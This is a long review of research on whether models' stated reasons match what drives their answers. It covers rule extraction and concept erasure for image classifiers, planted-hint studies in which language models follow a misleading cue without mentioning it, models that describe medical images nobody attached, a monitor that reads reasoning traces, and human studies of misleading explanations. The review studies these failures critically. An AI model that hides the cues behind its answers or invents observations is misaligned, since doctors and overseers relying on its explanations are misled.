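Like heatmap clustering, CoReX can also expose cues that nobody suspected. For a network that labelled faces as female or male, the largest group of images under "female" shared a rule about eyes above a smiling mouth. The network apparently treated a smile as evidence that the person was a woman. A smaller group shared a rule that used an artefact at the border of the picture. People name the concepts in these rules by looking at the images in which each filter contributed most, so they can still misname a concept.

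Finzel and colleagues report fidelity between 98.6% and 100% in all ten of their experiments. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers appear to have measured fidelity on the same images from which they learned the rules. The software they used can also cover an image that fits no general rule by adding it as a special case, which makes high agreement easy to reach.

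They also asked four people with expertise in birds to rank four kinds of explanation by usefulness: heatmaps, rules in words, the two combined, and official descriptions of the species. The raters preferred the combined explanations and the official descriptions. Their agreement was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The official descriptions contain no information about the network, so their high ranking suggests that the raters favored accurate descriptions of the birds. The study does not show whether the explanations would help anyone notice that a network had learned a false rule.

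### Matching outputs without matching reasons

A surrogate can agree with a network on nearly every case and still be wrong about how the network decides. Suppose an investigator had used the true benefit rule as a surrogate for one of Bench-Capon's networks. Its fidelity on ordinary applicants would have equalled the network's accuracy, about 99%. The investigator would have concluded that the network checks the applicant's age, although two of the three networks would have granted the benefit to a small child.

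Fidelity therefore needs support from a test that changes the network or its input, such as the masking step in CoReX. The table's third column gives the network's F1 score after the researchers masked only the concepts they had discarded as irrelevant, and the last column gives the score after they also masked the concepts in the rules.

| Images | Fidelity of the rules | F1, irrelevant concepts masked | F1, rule concepts masked too |
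|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and scrambled faces, training | 98.6% | 99.2 | 29.9 |
| Normal and scrambled faces, test | 99.8% | 99.2 | 66.9 |
| Women and men, training | 100% | 99.1 | 94.4 |
| Women and men, test | 99.8% | 87.1 | 80.8 |
| Teapots and vases | 99.7% | 100 | 100 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue, test | 99.8% | 93.7 | 93.7 |

The network clearly needed concepts from the rules for the scrambled faces, which have eyes, noses and mouths in the wrong places. For teapots and vases it did not need them at all, although the rules matched its labels almost perfectly. The network may have used other concepts all along, or it may have used spouts and handles and turned to something else only when they were missing.

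Finzel and colleagues consider the results strong support for their method. However, removing any 44 relevant filters, the number masked for the training faces, might damage a network. A stricter comparison would mask an equal number of equally relevant concepts that do not appear in the rules.

Masking also tests only the concepts in a rule, not the relation between them. If a network relies on the spout being to the right of the handle, a mirror image of the teapot should lower its confidence unless another rule covers that case. The recovered rule can thus supply a guess at what the model has learned, which the three-step method lacks, and a targeted test can check that guess.

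### Concepts that keep a label and concepts that change it

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the combinations of concepts that matter to a label, which masking all the concepts in a rule at once does not show. They search for two kinds of set. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label when the researchers erase all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label. A set is minimal if removing any concept from it would stop it from meeting its definition.

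For a picture that shows both a spout and a handle, the two kinds of explanation distinguish "and" from "or":

| Rule for "teapot" | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Spout and handle | {spout, handle} | {spout}, {handle} |
| Spout or handle | {spout}, {handle} | {spout, handle} |

An attribution method would give the two concepts equal scores under either rule.

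Abductive explanations can also reveal a cue that masking would miss. Suppose a network labels a picture "ship" if it finds either a hull or a harbour. If the hull remains, erasing the harbour does not change the label, so a tester might conclude that the network does not use the harbour. But the label also stays the same when only the harbour is left, which shows that the network would label an empty harbour "ship". In the teapot experiment, erasing everything except the spout and handle would show whether they are sufficient for the network, which masking them could not show.

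Canizales and colleagues name and erase concepts using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. CLIP turns captions about a concept into a vector, so nobody has to collect example images. The researchers translate the vision model's activations into CLIP's space, remove the chosen concepts, translate the result back and check whether the vision model's label changes.

With a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts, they could not try every combination. They assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original, so they can check each set by running the model once. They give some evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against a label. If flowers on a teapot count towards "vase", the spout alone might be enough for the label "teapot", but not once the flowers are restored.

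The researchers applied the method to groups of images that a model treats alike, such as all correctly labelled deer. They first excluded images for which the erasure procedure did not work. In most groups, ten or fewer explanations then covered every image they examined. "Harbour" was sufficient for some ships and "forest" for some deer, so the model could label these images correctly from the surroundings.

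Other explanations are harder to interpret. For satellite images of farmland, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations. The model may respond to something irrelevant, or the direction called "fairy" may represent something else. Canizales and colleagues also suggest that one model's many implausible explanations could result from inaccurate translation into CLIP's space. The language model Gemini 3 Pro judged which concepts were relevant, adding another source of error.

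A single image can also have many valid explanations. One version of the method found an average of over 10,000 abductive explanations per image for pictures of lakes that one model had labelled "pasture". Someone who shows only one of them could choose a sensible one that omits the harbour.

### Counting shortcuts before training and finding them afterwards

Researchers can use the rule and the training data to identify a neuro-symbolic model's risk of reasoning shortcuts before training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* treats the number of unintended maps that fit every label as a first indication of this risk.

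As before, a group of M states that share a label contributes a factor of M^M if the data include every state and the network can learn any map. The table compares three rules for two yes-or-no concepts, a and b, coded as 1 and 0.

| Label | Number of states with each label | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether a and b differ | 2, 2 | 2² × 2² = 16 | 15 |
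| Whether a or b is present | 1, 3 | 1 × 3³ = 27 | 26 |

The last row is the driving rule from earlier. A developer who saw this table could change the task so that the label distinguishes more states, or plan to annotate concepts.

Checking every map soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. Two yes-or-no concepts have 4⁴ = 256 possible maps, three have about 17 million and four have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The tool countrss therefore encodes the conditions as a logical formula with one solution for each map that fits, and estimates the number of solutions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* also describes a procedure by Takemura and colleagues (2026) that checks whether any shortcut exists instead of estimating how many there are.

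The countrss tool counts shortcuts on the assumption that the network extracts each concept separately. Such a network has only one shortcut for the task of deciding whether a and b differ, which is to swap 0 and 1, but a network that processes both inputs together has 15. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the network extracts each concept separately.

After training, the most direct test is to compare the reported concepts with human annotations. Accuracy and F1 show how many are wrong, and a confusion matrix, a table of true states against reported ones, shows which the model confuses. A further measure, concept collapse, shows whether the model has merged states:

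collapse = 1 − (number of states that the model ever reports / number of possible states)

The car that reports "red light" for a red light, a pedestrian or both uses only two of the four possible states, so its collapse is 0.5. Collapse cannot replace accuracy, because a car that swaps the names "red light" and "pedestrian" uses all four states and has a collapse of 0, but is wrong whenever only one of the two is present.

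Without annotations, developers can train several models and compare their concepts. If the models label equally well but differ in their concepts, at least one has learned a wrong concept. Of the 20 models that learned the parity of two bits, 11 had swapped 0 and 1. If the other nine identified the digits correctly, two models chosen at random would have about a 52% chance of disagreeing, so a developer would probably need to compare more than two. Models that agree may still all be wrong, because they may have learned the same shortcut.

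### Choosing a test

None of these tests of labels and rules checks whether a stated probability is correct. The maker of a targeted test decides how many cases carry each label, so the results cannot show whether a probability of 0.9 is correct for patients at a particular clinic. To check that, the developer needs labelled cases from the clinic and must measure calibration error separately for each label. If the prediction will change people's treatment, as with asthma and pneumonia, the developer also needs evidence of what happens under the new treatment.

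| Test | False concept | False relation | False probability | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets that vary one condition | Only if it causes wrong labels in the test | Yes, for the conditions tested | No | The relevant part of the rule, and inputs that differ in one condition |
| Challenge set for one concept | Only if it causes wrong labels in the test | Yes, if the model treats the concept as sufficient | No | Labelled examples of both classes that contain the concept |
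| TCAV direction and magnitude | No | Suggests one, by comparing classifiers | No | Examples of the concept and access to the network's activations |
| CoReX with masking | Stand-ins, if people name the filters correctly | Suggests one, which a targeted test must confirm | No | Access to the network, and people to interpret its filters |
| Abductive and contrastive explanations | Stand-ins that are in the vocabulary | Can separate "and" from "or" | No | A vocabulary, reliable concept vectors and a way to erase concepts |
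| Counting shortcuts | Shows the risk before training | No, because it assumes the rule is correct | No | The rule, and the concept combinations in the data |
| Comparison with concept labels | Yes | No | Only for confidence in concepts | Annotated inputs |
| Comparison of several trained models | Yes, if the models disagree | No | Can reveal unjustified confidence in concepts | Several models with accurate labels |
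| Calibration error for each label | No | No | Yes, for the population tested | Labelled cases from the population of use |
| Study of outcomes under the new treatment | No | No | Yes, for predictions that change treatment | An experiment, or reliable knowledge of how doctors chose treatments |

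## Correct answers with false stated reasons in language and vision-language models

Heatmaps, SHAP scores and recovered rules come from a separate program that examines the classifier, but a language model can write its own explanation. When someone asks it for a diagnosis, it gives a disease and a paragraph of reasons, and a vision-language model does the same for a photograph or a scan.

A model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, by choosing one likely piece of text after another, and the same training shapes both. Training favours explanations that resemble good human ones or that graders rate highly. Graders can judge whether an explanation sounds right, but they cannot see what determined the answer, so a model can learn to write convincing explanations without learning to write accurate ones.

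Many recent models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the response that users see. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, the trace can affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. But the trace can still omit something that influenced the answer, since the question is also part of the input and can affect the answer directly.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well models answer medical questions under altered conditions, includes a multiple-choice question that can illustrate the possible faults. The question shows a picture and asks for the diagnosis from five options (carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria). The correct answer is dermatomyositis, a disease that inflames the skin and muscles. The examples below assume that the picture shows a hand with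 raised red patches over the knuckles, a typical sign of the disease.

A model can correctly diagnose dermatomyositis and still give false reasons. It may misdescribe the picture, such as by reporting a rash on the eyelids when only a hand is visible. It may describe the knuckles correctly but have chosen the answer because of a hint in the prompt. Or it may describe knuckles when nobody attached a picture. A physician can check a description against the picture, but finding out what led the model to its answer requires an experiment that changes the input.

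### Correct diagnoses with flawed rationales

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a picture quiz. The prompt told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, answered the questions in their own field. Then, with the journal's official explanation available, they graded each part of the model's rationale as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

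GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 95.2% with reference works. Without them they scored 77.8%, which was not statistically significantly different from GPT-4V's score. But at least one part of the rationale was flawed in 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers (about 60 of 169). The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause.

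Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When other physicians regraded 34 questions, agreement on the image descriptions was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance. Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so the rest may have missed some. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own reasoning, so we don't know how often a doctor with the right answer would make similar mistakes.

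The review shows that the rationales were false about the patient or about medicine, but it does not show that they were unfaithful to the model's actual reasons. If GPT-4V misread the hand in the picture as a face and based its answer on that, "a rash on the eyelids" would be an accurate report of a false reason. The rationale would also be unfaithful if the answer came from something else. GPT-4V is an old model, and its error rates do not apply to current ones.

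### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can create a known reason for an answer by planting a hint. They add a sentence such as "The correct answer is option B", then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added hints to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, ChatGPT-5 answered 92% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89% and Claude 4.1 Opus 86%. With a hint to the right answer, all three scored 99% or 100%. With a hint to a wrong answer, they chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of the cases with a wrong hint.

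Wrong hints give clearer evidence than correct ones that a model uses the hints. A model that already answers 92% of the questions correctly will usually give the answer a correct hint suggests, even if it ignores the hint, so the hint can have decided only a few of those answers. When a model's answer changes from correct to incorrect after a wrong hint is added, there is much less doubt that the hint influenced it.

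*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a newer commercial model. The experiment compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One kind stated a fabricated clinical finding that supported a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the wrong option was correct. In the example question, the first might be a false claim that the patches have the surface pattern of lichen planus, and the second a statement that the answer is lichen planus.

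The models tested were GPT-5.4 and two with openly available reasoning traces, DeepSeek's small R1-14B and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b. The first two columns below cover all the questions. The last two cover a subset of 1,153 questions, for which another language model judged whether each response mentioned the planted sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after a fabricated finding | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the finding | Response omitted the assertion |
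|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion had more influence than the fabricated finding in every model, and the responses mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the assertion. An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for one attributed to the patient.

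Linzmayer and Elhadad also added true sentences that pointed to the right option, and these produced many correct answers for a bad reason. R1-14B answered 47% of the questions correctly without such a sentence and more than 88% with one, so at least 41 of every 100 questions had a right answer only because of the added sentence. Disclosure was measured only for misleading sentences, so it is unknown how many of these right answers came with explanations that left out the added sentence.

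The reasoning traces of the two open models were much more informative than their responses, and omitted the misleading sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. A smaller language model, used as a monitor and told what corrupted reasoning looks like, caught 78% of the corrupted decisions from an open model's traces and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. From the visible responses, it caught at most 32%. Developers of the leading commercial models withhold the full traces, so doctors who use these models see only the less informative text.

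### Whether omitting a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, against the usual interpretation of these tests, that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. If a hint towards dermatomyositis led the model to give more weight to the knuckles, "raised patches over the knuckles" is a true but incomplete reason for its answer.

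Linzmayer and Elhadad have some evidence of how this happens. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B reached the wrong option without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the planted sentence, and had the model finish the answer 30 times. Any remaining preference for the wrong option must then come from the text of the trace. The wrong option typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the planted sentence was a fabricated finding, and about 70% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The later rise may partly reflect models' ordinary tendency to settle on an answer late, which the study can't rule out because it didn't include traces from questions without a planted sentence for comparison.

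So these traces did contribute to the wrong answers. They were still misleading, because a reader would see an argument for lichen planus and have no way of knowing that a planted sentence had biased it.

The measured rates also depend on what counts as an admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter rule: mentioning a hint counts only if the trace relied on it to reach the answer, so a trace that mentions the hint and then dismisses it doesn't count. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) instructs its judge model to treat a trace as uninfluenced if it reaches the suggested option through the clinical evidence without mentioning the cue. That judgement alone would miss the 40 silent traces that Linzmayer and Elhadad examined. Percentages from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

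### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

When Gu and colleagues removed the pictures from questions from two medical journals, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions. Many of these questions describe the patient, so a good doctor could answer some of them from the text alone. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the picture and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3.4% without the picture because it usually declined to answer.

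When given the dermatomyositis example without its image, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini still answered "dermatomyositis", while o3 chose endocarditis. GPT-4o replied that it could not view the image and asked for a description.

The researchers also replaced pictures with ones that matched a wrong option, which changed the correct answer but left the text the same. On 40 selected questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-5 relied on learned links between pictures and answers rather than really integrating picture and text. But if GPT-5 had ignored the pictures, it would have repeated its first answers and been right on at most the 16.7% it had originally got wrong. Its higher score shows that it did use many of the new pictures. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may also have been harder to interpret than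 the originals. In the dermatomyositis example, GPT-5 gave the new correct answer for pictures of endocarditis and lichen planus, but still answered "dermatomyositis" for porphyria.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without attaching any pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the picture was missing or expressing any doubt. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models answered this way 90% to 100% of the time.

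The models invented specific details. When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described the filtering structures of a kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the branching fibres of heart muscle. In a further test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a skin mole and a heart tracing, 200 times each. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses.

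GPT-5 judged whether each response to the 200 questions acknowledged the missing picture, so the 60% figure may be too high. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which trains models to refuse when the picture is missing, found that both of its automated judges overestimated the rate compared with human checks.

Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. These percentages are not adjusted for guessing. A model that scored 70% on yes-or-no questions with images could keep about 71% of that score by guessing at random. Better evidence comes from a small language model that cannot process images. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it scored over 10% higher on average than radiologists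 who could see the images. It also wrote explanations that resembled the reference ones, although it could not see what they described.

GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models use hidden patterns in a benchmark only when they behave as if an image were present. They acknowledge that this explanation is an inference, and the new prompt also differed by including a request for a written reason.

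Models can also ignore images they are given. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that one medical model, trained with images by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards good outputs), described visual findings in 70% of its responses. In about 61% of those, it gave the same answer whatever the image showed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MedQA-MM* that six collections of medical image questions contain ways to reach the right answer without using the intended finding, but they warn that this does not mean models never use images.

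### False concepts, relations and probabilities in a written diagnosis

The three kinds of false reason can all appear in an answer to the dermatomyositis question. Suppose a model writes that the picture shows Gottron papules, the medical name for the raised patches over the knuckles. If the model actually responded to any redness on a hand, it used the name without tracking the concept. It may also have responded to a cue that has nothing to do with the skin. Wang and colleagues list text visible in the image, added markings and traces of the recording device among the cues that can reveal an answer. An explanation that cites Gottron papules when the model used such a cue is much more persuasive than a heatmap that marks the corner of the picture.

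A model's explanation can explicitly state a false relation. The model might describe the patches correctly and then write that the diagnosis must be dermatomyositis because lichen planus never affects the hands. The diagnosis is right, but lichen planus can affect the hands. A physician could catch this mistake by reading the explanation.

Other false relations never appear in the model's explanation. GPT-5 answered 37.7% of the 175 questions correctly without the pictures. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, its accuracy without pictures fell to 20.0%, the level of guessing. The model had apparently used the combination of options to pick the answer. It may have memorised some of the questions, or learned that quiz authors choose wrong options that resemble the right one. A rule such as "dermatomyositis is usually the answer when these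 four diseases appear beside it" is about quizzes, and an explanation that describes knuckles would not reveal it.

The model would also state a false probability if it claimed to be 95% certain of every answer in that set without seeing the pictures, since GPT-5's accuracy implies that it would be right 38% of the time. The prompt itself can also contain a false probability. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* plants some of its cues as base rates, meaning statements of how common a disease is. If a prompt gives a specialist clinic's rate of dermatomyositis, a model that repeats it to a family doctor's patient will overstate the risk, like the classifier that developers moved to a clinic with fewer ill patients.

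### Explanations that help predict a model's behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the explanations models give for their own answers. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient and gives age as a reason, an observer can expect a different answer for a younger patient who is otherwise the same.

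Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features.
3. Five other language models predict the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. They see the original answer both times.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

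The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 87%, the score is 0.07 / 0.20 = 35%, meaning they removed about a third of the errors. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model scored between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, the explanations raised prediction accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The average score was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

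Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

An explanation might help because it contains sensible reasoning about the case, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the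 models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the families, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it does not depend on information about the model's own workings.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that tests that plant hints will become uninformative, because newer models follow hints less and less often. But on medical questions, GPT-5.4 still chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an unsupported assertion that it was correct.

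The positive result is compatible with the failures. Its cases were short written descriptions that contained all the evidence, with no pictures to invent and no planted hints to conceal. The score is an average, so it can be positive even if some explanations mislead every observer. An explanation can also predict behaviour over a limited range of cases while leaving out a cue that stays the same throughout that range.

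GPT-5 changed its answer to the dermatomyositis question when the picture showed lichen planus, and an explanation that cites the knuckles could help someone predict that change. It would not help them predict that GPT-5 also answers "dermatomyositis" when there is no picture. Researchers could reveal this by including the question without its picture among the similar cases. An observer who believed the explanation would then expect the model to decline, and this wrong prediction would lower the score.

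## What people conclude from misleading explanations

The third premise of the usual argument for checking classifiers by their explanations is that readers will recognise a false reason. To do so, a reader must work out what the explanation shows, know that this is not what makes the label correct, and count it against the model even though the label is right.

Researchers use two kinds of wrong explanation to test what people conclude. One makes a false statement about the case, such as giving the wrong features for an architectural style. The other shows that the model relies on something irrelevant. In most experiments the researchers made the explanations themselves, so they know which ones are false, but the explanations do not describe a real model.

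### Working out what a heatmap shows

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn a model's rule from heatmaps. They showed 200 online participants jagged, random-looking curves with part of each curve highlighted. Every curve had one short stretch containing either a peak, which made the curve class A, or a valley, which made it class B. Without knowing this rule, participants predicted a simulated AI's label for 20 curves, seeing the right answer after each, and then for 20 more without feedback.

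For one group, the highlight marked the important stretch exactly. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways so that it only partly overlapped that stretch.

| Overlap | Correct predictions without feedback | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50%, so people learned almost nothing from heatmaps that were mostly in the right place. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but the fall from 85% to 70% was statistically significant.

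Even with perfect heatmaps, 31 of 51 participants named a wrong pattern, such as the curve's overall trend. The wrong answers in the other groups are harder to interpret, because participants who accurately described what a misplaced heatmap highlighted also counted as wrong. The curves had no meaning outside the experiment, whereas a doctor who reads a heatmap on an X-ray can draw on medical knowledge. That knowledge may make the model's rule easier to guess, but it may also lead the doctor to assume a sensible rule that the model does not use.

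### Harmless generalisations and irrelevant backgrounds

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), the psychologist Romy Müller studied whether people can judge a model's concepts. She told 33 participants that an AI had classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. For each of 60 pictures, participants saw five snippets from other pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised. They then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. There was no real AI, and Müller chose the snippets by hand.

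Suppose the picture shows a person walking on the tracks. The snippets could match it in five ways:

| Type of concept | What the snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
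| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to rate the generalisation as highly as the precise concept, since a person on the tracks is in danger whatever they are doing. Participants rated it lower, about the same as the concept that consistently misrepresented the action. Only about a third of their labels for these two kinds of concept mentioned an action, so many people may have seen both as "person on tracks". Treating them alike is also partly reasonable, because mistaking walking for standing matters little if the AI still detects the danger. Participants did notice when the snippets lost the person's position relative to the tracks.

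In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) then tested the background, a feature that should not matter. If all five snippets repeat the background of the original picture, the AI is apparently using the background and may fail in other places. The researchers warned their 59 participants that snippets could be too similar, which raised doubts about whether the AI would recognise other images. Each participant rated 128 examples in which four features either stayed the same or varied.

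| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The small difference for the background was not statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated same and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred varied ones. When the snippets varied in distance from the tracks, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They therefore sometimes gave higher ratings to an AI that had missed the most relevant feature and kept an irrelevant one.

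The ratings do not show whether people overlooked the repeated background or saw it and did not mind it. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, namely how well the snippets show the features that matter for danger, and ignored everything else.

Together, the two studies suggest that people penalise a model for missing a relevant feature but not for adding an irrelevant one. This seriously limits their ability to find spurious cues, because many classifiers use such cues alongside relevant features. Someone who judged the copyright-tag classifier this way might approve of an explanation that showed horses with tags, because it included the horses.

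### Wrong explanations of correct advice

When a label is right but its explanation is wrong, readers should accept the label and reject the explanation. They can mistakenly accept both and form a false belief, or reject both and get the answer wrong.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, looked for both failures. In their study, 160 online participants sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. They classified 6 buildings alone, then 12 with the help assigned to their group, then another 6 alone. GPT-4o supplied the advice and the explanations. The advice was always correct, but the wrong explanations described features of a different style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored each description from 0 to 5. The last column of the table shows these scores, averaged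 for each person and converted to a percentage.

| Help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2 |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4 |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0 |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impaired people's procedural knowledge, meaning their ability to do the task alone, but their tests do not support this. The difference between 63.3% and 72.5% is about half a building out of six and was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The group with wrong explanations also did about as well alone as the group that had received only advice, and it had improved since the start. The researchers acknowledge in their results that the data do not support their hypothesis about procedural knowledge.

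The evidence that people absorbed the false reasons is somewhat better. Those who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly less well than those who had received only advice, but not significantly less well than the other two groups.

Some people also rejected correct advice. The advice was always right, so participants who received it made mistakes only when they overruled it. They did so in 14% of cases with wrong explanations and 7.5% with correct ones, a significant difference. The figure was 12% with no explanation, so wrong explanations did little harm compared with giving none.

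*Explanations considered harmful*, by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, found a larger effect in a smaller experiment. In it, 22 master's students in artificial intelligence worked on 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. The advice was correct for 13 puzzles, but for 6 of these the explanation was misleading. In one puzzle, the student had to find the word that did not belong. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

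Students were less accurate when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a correct one. The standardised effect size was 0.51, and a randomly chosen score from the cases with correct explanations had a 79% chance of being higher than one from the cases with misleading explanations. Accuracy fell more among the students who did worst overall than among those who did best, but with 22 participants, each group had only a handful of people. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

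Cabitza and colleagues take these results as a sign that students were satisfied with the explanations and stopped checking the advice. They did not measure checking, and a lack of it cannot explain the errors by itself, because the advice was correct and a student who accepted it unchecked would have given the right answer. The students who made mistakes must have rejected or misunderstood the advice. Some may have noticed that the explanation was bad and mistakenly concluded that the answer was too, which would also fit the finding that their confidence did not fall. Each puzzle apparently came with only one kind of explanation, so differences in puzzle difficulty could also account for some of the difference in results.

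### Trust in a system that guesses

In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), 162 people took part in an online survey experiment with a system called SAL3, which predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. SAL3 made its predictions at random, and the researchers selected cases so that it was right half the time. Each participant made eight predictions, saw SAL3's answer and decided whether to change their own.

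One group saw only SAL3's answers, while the other also saw explanations, such as a statement that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. The figures came from real data but played no part in how SAL3 chose its answer, and the program picked whichever kind of explanation would look more persuasive.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
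| Switching to SAL3's answer after disagreeing | 2.18 | 1.04–4.56 |
| Higher confidence in the final answer | 2.06 | 1.04–4.07 |
| Stronger agreement with "I trust the system" | 2.68 | 1.36–5.31 |
| Greater willingness to let it label the rest alone | 1.98 | 1.05–3.72 |

An odds ratio of 2.18 would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 69%. The intervals are wide, and three of them start just above 1, so the true effects could be very small.

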